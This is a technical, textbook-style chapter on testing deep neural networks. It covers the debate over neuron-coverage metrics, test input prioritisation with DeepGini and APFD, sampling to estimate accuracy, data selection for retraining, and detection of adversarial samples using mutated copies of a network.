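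In a more relevant experiment, on retraining, Dong and colleagues measured how much each set of adversarial samples raised coverage and how much retraining on those samples changed the network's robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage, which correlated negatively with the CLEVER score on CIFAR10. They tentatively suggest that retraining can in effect produce a new network. Some of the study's correlations varied with the type of network.

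Later work has not settled the question in coverage's favour. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) used one tool to compare several criteria and found many of them insensitive to a test suite's functional diversity and its ability to detect defects. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics*, Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025) studied testing without an oracle, which they say earlier studies had neglected. Using metamorphic testing, they found some criteria useful in a correlation analysis but not robust enough in what they call an invariability analysis. A coverage score that generally tracks the quality of test sets can still be too unstable for choosing between two particular test sets.

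### What else raises the score

A suite can score higher simply because it is larger. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, an extended version of an ICSE 2023 paper, compared CIFAR10's 10,000 test images with noisy copies of just 100 of them. The figures show how much each suite added to the coverage of the training data on ResNet50:

| Criterion | 10,000 test images | 10,000 noisy copies | 100,000 noisy copies |
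|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15% | 2.52% | 4.54% |
| Top-k neuron coverage (k = 10) | 0.38% | 0.36% | 0.68% |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 8.52% | 26.96% | 28.37% |

Making ten times as many copies of the same 100 photographs nearly doubled the first two scores, so a fair comparison needs suites of equal size, as in the Harel-Canada study. Size matters much less for k-multisection coverage, which barely rose between 10,000 and 100,000 copies. However, the noisy copies scored three times as high on this measure as the same number of real photographs, presumably because noise pushes activations into sections that ordinary images do not reach.

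Unusual inputs can raise coverage even if they cause no errors. Yuan and colleagues added C&W perturbations to 1,000 test images but kept the changes too weak to alter the network's answers. On ResNet50, these harmless changes raised boundary coverage by 3.33%, while the full 10,000 unaltered test images did not raise it at all. Nearly fifty times as many adversarial samples that did fool the network raised it by only 3.94%. In this case, boundary coverage depended mostly on the perturbation and hardly at all on whether it caused errors. The result depends on the attack, since harmless PGD perturbations left boundary coverage at zero.

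Most of these studies also use adversarial samples as a stand-in for faults. Byun and colleagues distinguish a failure to generalise, such as confusing a mule with a donkey, from a lack of adversarial robustness, such as labelling an altered donkey as a cat. They compare this to the difference between functional testing and penetration testing, in which a tester acts as an attacker. The negative results above therefore do not rule out coverage as a good guide to ordinary mistakes, even if it is no guide to adversarial samples.

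Byun's group studied ordinary mistakes directly, with nine models for MNIST, CIFAR10 and driving. They judged coverage criteria by how many failures the resulting test suites triggered, how closely the suites resembled the expected inputs and how much retraining on them helped. The results depended heavily on the dataset, the network and the settings. Their own criterion, manifold combination coverage, counts combinations of features that a separate model extracts from the inputs, much like input distribution coverage. Its suites matched the expected mix of inputs better than suites from neuron-based criteria did, and triggered nearly as many failures.

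### Neural Coverage

Yuan's group concluded that the older criteria fail because they treat neurons as separate units and sort their continuous outputs into a few states. They listed eight requirements for a better criterion:

1. It describes each neuron's continuous output precisely.
2. It captures correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the outputs of a layer are distributed.
4. It reflects where those outputs are dense and where they are sparse.
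5. It can make use of the training data.
6. It allows matrix calculations, which graphics processors perform quickly.
7. It takes little work to update when new inputs arrive.
8. It has no hyperparameters.

They judge that none of twelve earlier criteria meets all eight requirements, but that their own criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), does. This is unsurprising, since they drew up the requirements themselves.

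NLC measures how widely the activations in a layer vary and how strongly they vary together. A neuron's variance is the average squared distance of its activations from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their distances from their means. It is positive if the neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. For a layer with m neurons,

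NLC = (sum of |covariance of i and j| over all neurons i and j) / m².

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance, so the sum includes both variances and covariances. The network's score is the sum of its layers' scores.

The four-neuron layer from the earlier example has activations of (0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7) on input A and (0.7, 0.1, 0.75, 0.3) on input B. The four variances add up to 0.166. The absolute covariances between different neurons add up to 0.36, counting each pair twice. The total is 0.526, and dividing by 16 gives an NLC of 0.033. NLC requires no threshold, but it isn't a percentage, so 0.033 is meaningful only when compared with another suite's score on the same network.

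In the experiment with noisy copies, NLC was 1.03 for the real test images, 0.47 for 100,000 copies and 0.05 for 10,000 copies. NLC also rose more for successful attacks than for harmless perturbations. The 10,000 test images added about 1.0 to NLC, C&W samples added 2.4 and PGD samples added 22.9, while 1,000 images with harmless perturbations added at most 0.20. Computing NLC for 10,000 CIFAR10 images took 4.4 seconds, compared with more than seven minutes for distance-based surprise coverage.

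### The 2026 critique

Kim and colleagues challenged the formula and the experiments at ICSE 2026. Kim and Yoo had a stake in the dispute because they had helped create surprise adequacy, which NLC outperformed in these experiments. But readers can check the main objection with simple arithmetic.

Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is (100 + 100)/2 = 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite scores lower even though it contains every test in the smaller one and may test important borderline cases.

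Yuan's group knew that variance can fall, so their program updates the score only when new inputs raise it. This makes the result depend on the order of the tests:

| Order | After the first pair | After the second pair |
|---|---|---|
| ±10, then ±5 | 100 | 100 (the program ignores ±5) |
| ±5, then ±10 | 25 | 62.5 |

The rule prevents the score from dropping during a run, but it does not solve the original problem. In the second order, all four tests together still score lower than ±10 alone.

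To see how much this matters, Kim's group shuffled the test images 20 times for each of three networks on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A 10% difference could easily hide the effect of adding a few hundred tests to a large suite, but it would not change NLC's ranking of real images and noisy copies, whose scores differ by a factor of two or more.

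The critics also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every case. Layers with larger activations have larger variances, so one layer can dominate a simple sum. The last layer may be the most informative, but NLC's designers meant to capture every layer. Kim's group suggests reporting a separate score for each layer. But one suite may then score higher than another on one layer and lower on a different one, so the scores would not give an overall ranking.

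Adding up covariances also discards information about which neurons vary together. In one of the critics' examples, two layers each have three neurons with a variance of 4. In the first layer, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, as do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The sum is 16 for both layers. Kim's group proposes using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. A serious weakness is that the determinant is zero if any neuron in the layer never changes, or if the suite has no more inputs than the layer has neurons. The critics acknowledge that the determinant takes more computation and doesn't solve NLC's fundamental problems.

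Kim's group objected to the rankings that Yuan's group treated as correct in its experiments. For one ranking, Yuan's group assumed that real test images are more diverse than noisy copies of 100 images. Kim's group compared the overall pattern of activations that each set produced. Copies of 100 random images came very close to the full test set, while copies of 100 similar images differed from it almost 200 times as much. So a random sample can preserve the overall pattern, but that does not make its noisy copies equally good tests, because adding noise to 100 photographs will not produce a view of a truck that none of them shows.

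A second ranking was based on the assumption that harmless perturbations make weaker tests. The critics made 101 faulty CIFAR10 networks with DeepCrime, the mutation tool based on real faults. The original test images killed 44 of these mutants and the perturbed images killed 46. The critics explain that even a harmless perturbation moves an image closer to the decision boundary, where a changed network is more likely to err. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that such images are useless, but a difference of two mutants is too small to show that they are better than the originals. The experiment also doesn't reproduce the original comparison, because the critics perturbed the whole test set instead of only 1,000 images.

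### Must a coverage score never fall?

Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion must be monotonic (adding tests never lowers the score), independent of test order, and bounded by a known maximum. They base this on a textbook definition in which a coverage criterion sets requirements that a test suite must meet. But this definition alone doesn't show that a score without these properties is useless, so each property needs its own justification.

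If the aim is to find failures, there is a strong case for monotonicity. Adding tests to a suite doesn't remove any of the failures it already finds, so the larger suite should score at least as high. The argument fails if the aim is to estimate how often a network will make errors in use. Adding 5,000 foggy pictures to a representative test set could make that estimate less accurate, and a measure of how well the set matches real conditions should fall.

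Order independence is harder to dispute, because a fixed network makes the same mistakes whatever order the images come in. NLC's formula has this property, and only the rule that ignores decreases breaks it.

Cut-offs guarantee both properties, but the critics suggest that continuous measures of volume might also work. For a single neuron, the simplest is the distance between its lowest and highest activations. If two tests produce activations of −10 and 10, the distance is 20, and it stays at 20 when tests producing −5 and 5 are added, whatever the order. But this measure ignores everything between the extremes, and one unusual input can determine the score. Volume is also much harder to calculate for a layer with thousands of neurons.

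A known maximum lets a tester express coverage as a percentage and set a target, but it does not make the target meaningful. Yuan and colleagues note that CIFAR10's training images alone can bring ResNet50 to 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2, after which the score cannot guide further tests.

The NLC paper had already explained why its metric has no maximum. Yuan's group argued that network coverage is not directly comparable to code coverage, because a statement is either covered or not, while activations are continuous and neurons work together. They therefore advised developers to push NLC as high as they can. The critics reply that this gives developers no indication of when to stop. Both points can be right, because a score can be useful for guiding testing even if it can't be used to decide when to stop.

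### Stopping, comparing and guiding

Deciding when to stop testing is the most demanding use of coverage. Guo and colleagues describe test generators that run until they reach a coverage target or use up their computing budget. A target is justified only if few failures remain to be found after it is reached, and none of the studies above establishes such a level for any criterion. Yuan's group suggests that exploration is nearly complete when variance stops rising. But a score can also level off because the generator is stuck, as happened when DeepHunter used neuron coverage on one CIFAR10 network. A programmer can read an uncovered line of code and write a test for it, but Byun's group points out that it is unclear what an uncovered neuron means or what a tester should do about it.

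Two suites can be compared without a maximum score if they are similar in size and run on the same network with the same settings. Kim and colleagues recommend evaluating criteria on a series of suites, each adding tests to the one before, so that nobody has to assume which suite is stronger. They also recommend checking scores against real or artificial faults, not only adversarial samples. They accept that NLC may help researchers compare test sets if the researchers account for its tendency to fall.

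Guiding a generator is the least demanding use, since the score only has to indicate whether a new input is worth keeping. The critics consider NLC suitable for this, again apart from its lack of monotonicity, and regard this part of the original study as properly designed. Yuan's group started from 1,000 test images and ran each search for up to 10,000 rounds or six hours. The results for ResNet50 on CIFAR10 show how much the choice of criterion matters:

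| Guidance | Images kept | Misclassified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 10,000 | 4,730 | 47% |
| Neuron coverage | 1,817 | 1,063 | 59% |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 | 0 | – |
| Top-k patterns | 9,380 | 5,983 | 64% |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 889 | 743 | 84% |
| NLC | 10,000 | 8,716 | 87% |

With most criteria, the images kept were more likely to cause errors, but several criteria led to so many images being rejected that the search found fewer errors than random changes did. Surprise coverage also did worse because it was slow to calculate. The guided searches had one advantage over the random search, since they could try up to 50 changes per round while the random search kept its first. Automatic measures rated NLC's images as more natural than the random ones, but the rules allowed large changes and people did not check whether the images still matched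 their labels, so some of the 8,716 errors may not be real failures.

Random changes are also a weak baseline. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared coverage-guided generation with attacks that follow the network's gradient. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022), which re-examined the study, the coverage-guided method was less effective at finding defects and improving robustness. This is unsurprising, since gradient-based attacks choose changes that make an error more likely, while coverage only indicates whether an input is new.

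Coverage may be more useful for finding different kinds of errors than for finding as many as possible. In Yuan's experiment on ImageNet, random changes caused 6,448 errors with 595 different wrong labels. The search guided by neuron coverage caused about half as many errors, 3,309, but with 672 different wrong labels.

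## Which test inputs are worth labelling by hand?

Test generation and everyday use of a model produce far more inputs than people can label. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) notes that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. Some inputs also need an expert, such as a doctor for a medical scan. A tester with 10,000 images and a budget for 200 labels has to choose which 200 images to label.

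The best choice depends on what the labels are for. Hu, Guo and colleagues, in *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, surveyed 90 papers, most of which address one of three tasks:

- To find failures, the tester ranks the inputs so that those the model gets wrong come first.
- To estimate accuracy, the tester picks a small sample that represents the whole collection.
- To retrain the model, the tester looks for inputs whose labels would improve it most.

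These aims can conflict. A sample full of failures is useful for debugging, but it makes the model look far less accurate than it is.

### Ranking by uncertainty

Feng and colleagues' method, DeepGini, treats a classifier's softmax values as probabilities and ranks inputs by how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. If the probabilities for C classes are p₁ to p_C,

DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²).

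The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's output probabilities would differ. For a model with two classes and an output of (0.9, 0.1), the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. For (0.5, 0.5), it is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the highest possible score with two classes. People label the inputs with the highest scores first.

Two simpler measures of uncertainty are 1 minus the highest probability and the margin between the two highest. With two classes, these scores always produce the same ranking as DeepGini, because each depends only on the larger probability. With three classes, the rankings can differ. An input with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a DeepGini score of 0.5, below the 0.56 of an input with (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Both simpler scores rank the first input as more uncertain, because its highest probability is lower and its top two classes are tied.

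### Measuring how good a ranking is

The usual metric is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when failures appear earlier in the ranking:

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (failures × inputs) + 1 / (2 × inputs).

Suppose that a network sorts five pictures into cars and faces and gets two of them wrong. DeepGini ranks them as follows:

| Position | Probabilities | DeepGini | Network's answer |
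|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.495 | wrong |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.48 | right |
| 3 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.42 | wrong |
| 4 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.18 | right |
| 5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.02 | right |

The failures are in positions 1 and 3, so APFD is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7. The best order would score 0.8, the worst would score 0.2, and random orders average 0.5.

The best possible APFD score is 1 minus half the network's error rate. It is 99.5% for a network that misclassifies 1% of its inputs but only 85% for one that misclassifies 30%, so APFD values from different datasets are not directly comparable. To avoid this problem, Feng and colleagues rescale the metric so that the best order always scores 1.

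### Other ways to rank

A tester can also rank inputs by coverage, either by how much each input covers alone or by how much it adds to the inputs already chosen. Both methods work poorly. Every input has the same top-k neuron coverage, for example, so the first method cannot rank inputs by that measure. With the second, a few inputs soon cover everything the full set can cover, and the rest add nothing. In Feng and colleagues' experiment with LeNet-5 on MNIST, 22 of the 10,000 test images activated all the neurons that the full set could activate at a threshold of 0.75. Ranking by added coverage at this threshold had a rescaled APFD of 0.384, compared with 0.984 for DeepGini. Ranking by k-multisection coverage reached 0.599 but took more than nine hours, while DeepGini took half a second.

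A tester using surprise adequacy can start by labelling the inputs least like the training data. Mutation-based ranking relies on the assumption that failures lie near a decision boundary. Hu and colleagues describe PRIMA, which makes small changes to both the model and the input, records which changes alter the output, and trains a second model to rank the inputs from these records.

Diversity-based methods are designed to avoid selecting many similar inputs. Adaptive Test Selection (ATS) compares the three highest class scores of each input and favours new patterns. This requires many comparisons between inputs, and *MetaSel* (2025) describes ATS as one of the most computationally intensive approaches.

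### How well simple scores do

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared DeepGini with 38 other rankings. They wrote their own code without consulting the original program, and repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained networks. Three of the four tasks used images, and the fourth was to sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. Each cell below gives the average APFD in per cent on the ordinary test set, followed by the figure after they added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or misspelt reviews:

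| Ranking | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR10 | IMDb | Time on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
| 1 minus highest probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 | 1 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 | 1,060 s |
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 38.6 / 45.0 | 41.3 / 45.4 | 48.6 / 46.5 | 26.5 / 30.8 | 11 s |

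DeepGini clearly beat surprise and coverage, as Feng's group had reported, but it had no significant advantage over ranking inputs by the model's highest class probability. Neuron coverage did worse than a random order on every test set. Using the highest probability requires no extra computation, so it is the baseline that more elaborate rankings have to beat.

Few later methods have consistently beaten the classic uncertainty scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, tested 22 earlier ranking methods on six datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and a partly adversarial version. The classic uncertainty scores had average ranks between 5.8 and 6.7, while the newer methods built for prioritisation ranged from 5.8 to 10.7. PRIMA, for instance, beat DeepGini on ordinary Fashion MNIST images (85.4% against 83.7%) but lost on CIFAR10 (70.0% against 77.2%).

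Li and colleagues' own method, DuFP, did better, with the highest APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second highest in the other four. It compares an input's activations with those of the training examples and combines two scores. One is high if another class fits the input nearly as well as the predicted class, and the other is high if few training examples of the predicted class lie nearby. These results come from the method's inventors, and the gain over DeepGini on ordinary images was often small, for example 78.8% against 77.2% on CIFAR10.

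### Confident mistakes and shifted data

Uncertainty scores miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the network in the five-picture example had misclassified the first and last pictures, APFD would have been 0.5, no better than a random order. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which existing methods could not detect misclassified inputs with low uncertainty and wasted labels on uncertain inputs that were correctly classified.

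Adversarial samples can either hide this weakness or expose it. Weiss and Tonella left them out because many attacks stop as soon as a wrong class narrowly wins. The original class then still has a high probability, so DeepGini easily spots the sample. DeepGini's APFD on MNIST was above 98% in the original experiments with adversarial samples but 87.8% with corrupted images. The results on SVHN, the collection of house numbers, in Li and colleagues' study point the other way:

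| Ranking | Ordinary | Corrupted | Half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 88.7 | 87.8 | 50.3 |
| PRIMA | 82.5 | 82.1 | 58.6 |
| ATS | 82.0 | 81.4 | 58.1 |
| Neuron coverage | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| DuFP | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |

When the test set included adversarial samples, DeepGini did no better than chance and neuron coverage ranked first. This is probably because some of the attacks, such as PGD, can keep changing an input after the predicted label has changed, until the network assigns high confidence to the wrong label. Adversarial test sets can therefore favour or penalise uncertainty scores, depending on when the attack stops.

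Natural changes in the data also make ranking harder. In Weiss and Tonella's MNIST experiment, DeepGini's APFD fell by more than ten percentage points when corrupted images were added. Part of that fall comes from the metric, since more failures lower the best possible score, but this maximum dropped only from about 99.6% to 96.8%.

### Failures with the same cause

APFD counts every misclassified input as a separate fault. But if a hundred misread digits come from the same gap in the training data, labelling the first few may be enough to reveal the problem. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts groups of similar failures. It uses a separate network to extract features from the misclassified inputs, then clusters inputs with similar features.

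Retraining networks on 85% of the inputs in one cluster tested whether the cluster represents a shared cause. On MNIST, accuracy on the rest of that cluster rose by an average of 67 percentage points, compared with 21 points on other clusters. The larger gain within the cluster supports the method, although the gain elsewhere suggests that the causes overlap.

One study compared 15 selection methods with budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. For one film-review classifier, DeepGini selected an average of 63.5 misclassified reviews and random selection 18, but both covered three clusters. A method that mixes uncertain inputs with randomly chosen unfamiliar ones found fewer than 30 failures but covered more than five clusters. On a small MNIST network, by contrast, DeepGini found ten times as many failures as random selection and more than eight times as many clusters.

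Distance-based surprise found the most failures in this study, averaging 105 in the classification experiments against 59 for DeepGini. This seems to contradict Weiss and Tonella, but the measures differ. APFD covers the whole ranking, while Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first 50 to 200 inputs. On two-class tasks, DeepGini is also at a disadvantage among those first inputs, because it ranks highest the inputs to which the model gives almost equal probabilities for both classes, and the model should get about half of those right.

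Even so, the surprise result needs replication. On average, the same film-review classifier misclassified 124 of the 125 reviews selected by surprise. Reversing its answers on those reviews would make nearly all of them correct, and it would be remarkable if a score based on the network's own activations could correct it so reliably.

### Estimating accuracy from a few labels

Random sampling is hard to beat for estimating accuracy. If a network is 95% accurate, an estimate from 100 random labels is typically off by about two percentage points, no matter how many unlabelled inputs there are. In Zhang and colleagues' classification experiments, estimates from random samples were off by an average of 1.97 points. The error was about 36 points for DeepGini and 73 for distance-based surprise, because both are designed to pick inputs that the model is likely to get wrong.

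Some methods try to choose a more representative sample. Cross Entropy-based Sampling (CES) looks for inputs whose activations in the last hidden layer have nearly the same distribution as those of the whole set. PACE divides the inputs into clusters and picks typical examples from each. Across Zhang and colleagues' 30 experiments, the average error was 5.1 points for CES, 3.3 for PACE and 1.9 for random sampling.

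A tester can label more of the likely failures and still get a fair estimate of the error rate by correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose a model is uncertain about 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the tester labels 50 uncertain and 50 confident ones. If 20 of the uncertain inputs and one of the confident ones are wrong, the error rate in the sample is 21%. Scaling each group's error rate to its full size gives an estimated 40 errors among the 100 uncertain inputs and 18 among the 900 confident ones, so the corrected estimate is 5.8%.

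DeepEST, a method that favours likely failures, had an average error of 22.7 points in the classification experiments. The reported figures match the raw error rates of its samples, so they are probably a poor guide to how it would perform with a correction. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) similarly found that, for language models that classify code, uncertainty was better for finding failures early, while internal representations were more robust for estimating accuracy.

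Other methods need no new labels. Hu and colleagues describe one that uses labelled data to find a confidence threshold such that the share of inputs above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate on the labelled data, 90% of those inputs lie above the threshold. If 80% of the new inputs do, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 80%. The estimate will be too high if the model is confidently wrong on the new data.

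### Choosing data for retraining

The best inputs for finding failures may be poor for improving the model, and vice versa. *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026) notes that uncertainty scores tend to select inputs near the decision boundary, which may leave much of the input space uncovered. In Zhang and colleagues' classification experiments, retraining on the most surprising inputs lowered accuracy by an average of 0.28 points, even though those inputs included the most failures. Retraining on inputs chosen by DeepGini raised accuracy by 3.59 points, and retraining on those chosen by k-multisection coverage raised it by 4.37. The largest gains came from adversarial data, while retraining on ordinary data often made little difference or reduced accuracy.

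Weiss and Tonella compared retraining on inputs chosen by DeepGini with retraining on the same number of random inputs. DeepGini's choices improved accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.17 percentage points more than random ones when the inputs were ordinary, and by 0.37 to 1.30 points more when corrupted inputs were included. Some coverage methods did worse than random selection. Hu and colleagues cite a study in which random selection did better than the specialised methods once more than 70% of the available inputs came from a changed distribution.

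Published gains from retraining can be overstated. Hu and colleagues found that about half of the retraining studies tested the new model on the same data they had selected the training inputs from, so the model had already trained on some of the test inputs. They recommend using a separate test set, and retraining on the old and new data together so that the model does not get worse at its original task. Zhang and colleagues found that combining the data gave larger improvements in 20 of 32 comparisons on steering angles, but using only the new data was better in 25 of 28 comparisons on Android malware.

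## Can mutated copies of a network expose an adversarial sample?

Testers can wait for people to label suspicious inputs, but a network in use has to classify each input immediately. Wang and colleagues adapted mutation testing to detect adversarial samples during use. Their detector flags an input if many mutants of the network label it differently from the original.

### Shifting the decision boundary

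The method depends on the hypothesis that adversarial samples lie just across the decision boundary, since most attacks look for a small change that makes the network err. Mutating the network moves this boundary slightly, which can easily change the label of an input so close to it. Most normal inputs lie too far away for their labels to change.

Wang and colleagues used four of *DeepMutation*'s operators for trained networks: weight shuffling (WS), neuron switch (NS), Gaussian fuzzing (GF) and neuron activation inverse (NAI). GF replaces randomly chosen weights with random values with the same mean and spread as the layer's weights, and NAI multiplies a neuron's weights by −1.

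The mutation rate sets how much of the network an operator changes. At a rate of 5%, for example, NAI inverts 12 of the 236 neurons in the MNIST network.

A badly damaged mutant would label nearly every input differently from the original. The detector therefore uses only mutants that keep at least 90% of the original's accuracy on the test images. For a network with 90.5% accuracy, the limit is about 81.5%. This limit is fairly loose, because a mutant that only just meets it mislabels at least a tenth of the images that the original labels correctly. Ahmed and colleagues still used it in 2026 for the DeepMutation++ mutants in their comparison.

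The label change rate (LCR) of an input x is the share of mutants that change its label:

LCR(x) = (number of mutants that give x a different label from the original's) / (number of mutants).

If 60 out of 500 mutants change an input's label, its LCR is 12%.

### Stopping when the votes are clear

Running 500 mutants on every input would be slow, and often a few dozen are enough. So Wang and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s, to stop running mutants as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester chooses an LCR threshold, a margin around it and a bound on the probability of each kind of error.

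Suppose that the threshold is 0.10, the margin is 0.01 and both error bounds are 0.05. The test then compares an LCR of 0.09 with an LCR of 0.11. If z of the first n mutants have changed the label,

ratio = (0.09^z × 0.91^(n − z)) / (0.11^z × 0.89^(n − z)).

The top line is the probability of these votes if the true LCR is 9%, and the bottom line is their probability if it is 11%. The ratio starts at 1. Each label change multiplies it by 0.09/0.11 ≈ 0.818, and each unchanged label multiplies it by 0.91/0.89 ≈ 1.022. The detector flags the input once the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 or below, and clears it once the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19.

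| Mutants so far | Ratio if every mutant changes the label | Ratio if no mutant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 1.02 |
| 14 | 0.060 | 1.37 |
| 15 | 0.049 (flagged) | 1.40 |
| 132 | – | 18.8 |
| 133 | – | 19.2 (cleared) |

With these settings, the detector flags an input after 15 label changes in a row, but clears one only after 133 mutants in a row leave the label unchanged. Most inputs produce a mixture of changed and unchanged labels, and one change cancels out about nine unchanged labels. An input with a label change rate (LCR) of 50% needs about 33 mutants on average, and one with an LCR of 3% needs about 190. An input with an LCR very close to 10% would need nearly 2,000, so a practical detector also needs a limit on the number of mutants.

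This calculation updates the ratio after every mutant. The algorithm printed in the paper updates it only after a label change, so the test would never stop for an input whose label never changed.

An error bound of 5% means that the test puts an input's LCR on the wrong side of the threshold at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that 95% of alarms are correct, because a normal input can also have a high LCR.

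### How well LCR separates the inputs

Wang and colleagues tested the detector on an MNIST network with 98.3% accuracy and a CIFAR10 network with 90.5%. They used up to 1,000 normal images and up to 1,000 samples from each of five attacks: FGSM, JSMA, C&W, DeepFool and a black-box attack. DeepFool looks for the shortest route across the decision boundary. In the black-box attack, the attacker trains a substitute network on the target network's outputs and applies FGSM to the substitute. They also included ordinary test images that the network misclassified, which the paper counts as adversarial too.

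For each setting, they made 500 mutants that met the accuracy limit. With NAI, the average LCRs (in per cent) were:

| Inputs | MNIST, 1% of neurons | MNIST, 5% | CIFAR10, 0.3% | CIFAR10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
| Misclassified | 14.6 | 32.5 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| FGSM | 47.6 | 54.5 | 14.1 | 27.9 |
| JSMA | 50.8 | 59.1 | 28.7 | 47.8 |
| C&W | 12.1 | 27.7 | 19.8 | 34.0 |
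| Black-box | 44.9 | 54.0 | 10.4 | 21.7 |
| DeepFool | 37.6 | 50.3 | 30.8 | 47.7 |

Every adversarial group had a much higher average LCR than the normal images. The order of the groups fits the boundary hypothesis less well. C&W searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its samples should lie closest to the boundary and have the highest LCR. On MNIST, they had the lowest LCR of all the attacks, while FGSM samples had one of the highest, even though FGSM does not minimise the change. Distance from the boundary is therefore probably not the only thing that makes an input sensitive to mutation.

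A large ratio between the averages doesn't guarantee a useful detector. When NS changed 0.5% of the CIFAR10 network, DeepFool samples had an average LCR of 0.86%, 43 times the 0.02% for normal images. But that still means that, on average, fewer than one mutant in a hundred changed a DeepFool sample's label.

Wang and colleagues also compared LCR with two simpler baselines. One combines an estimate of how common an input's activations are with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. The other leaves the network alone and makes random changes to the input. The table gives the ROC-AUC in per cent:

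| Inputs | Density and uncertainty | Changed inputs | NAI mutants | GF mutants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 90.6 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 97.5 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 98.1 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| MNIST, C&W | 97.9 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| MNIST, black-box | – | 94.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 |
| MNIST, misclassified | – | 97.0 | 96.9 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR10, FGSM | 72.2 | 91.0 | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR10, JSMA | 91.5 | 87.5 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
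| CIFAR10, C&W | 92.2 | 83.9 | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR10, black-box | – | 92.5 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| CIFAR10, misclassified | – | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 |

A baseline won four of these ten comparisons: FGSM on both datasets, C&W on MNIST and the black-box attack on CIFAR10. Mutation won the other six, but only if the tester can choose the best operator for each kind of input. In practice, the tester has to choose an operator before knowing the attack. With NAI alone, mutation won five of the ten, so LCR is a good signal but not clearly better than the baselines.

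### From a good signal to an alarm

To turn LCR into a detector, Wang and colleagues had to set a threshold. An unknown attack has an unknown LCR, so they based the threshold on normal images. In the most sensitive setting, it was the upper end of the confidence interval for their average LCR, or about 6% for NAI on CIFAR10. The detector then performed as follows:

| Operator | MNIST: adversarial caught | MNIST: normal cleared | CIFAR10: adversarial caught | CIFAR10: normal cleared |
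|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAI | 96.4% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 74.0% |
| GF | 94.9% | 90.8% | 85.5% | 79.3% |
| WS | 91.4% | 92.9% | 74.8% | 81.6% |
| NS | 83.9% | 94.7% | 56.6% | 84.6% |

The operators that caught more adversarial samples also raised more false alarms on normal images. NAI, which caught the most, wrongly flagged 26% of normal CIFAR10 images. The choice of threshold explains this, because a limit just above the average LCR will flag many normal images. The CIFAR10 figures for adversarial samples leave out the black-box attack because the substitute network was less than 50% accurate. That attack had the lowest LCR of any adversarial group on CIFAR10, so including it would probably have lowered the average.

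With such a false alarm rate, most alarms would be wrong if attacks were rare. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 inputs are adversarial. The NAI detector would catch about 91 of them, but it would also flag 26% of the 9,900 normal inputs, or 2,574. Of the 2,665 alarms, 91 would be right, or about 3%. The same calculation for MNIST gives about 9%.

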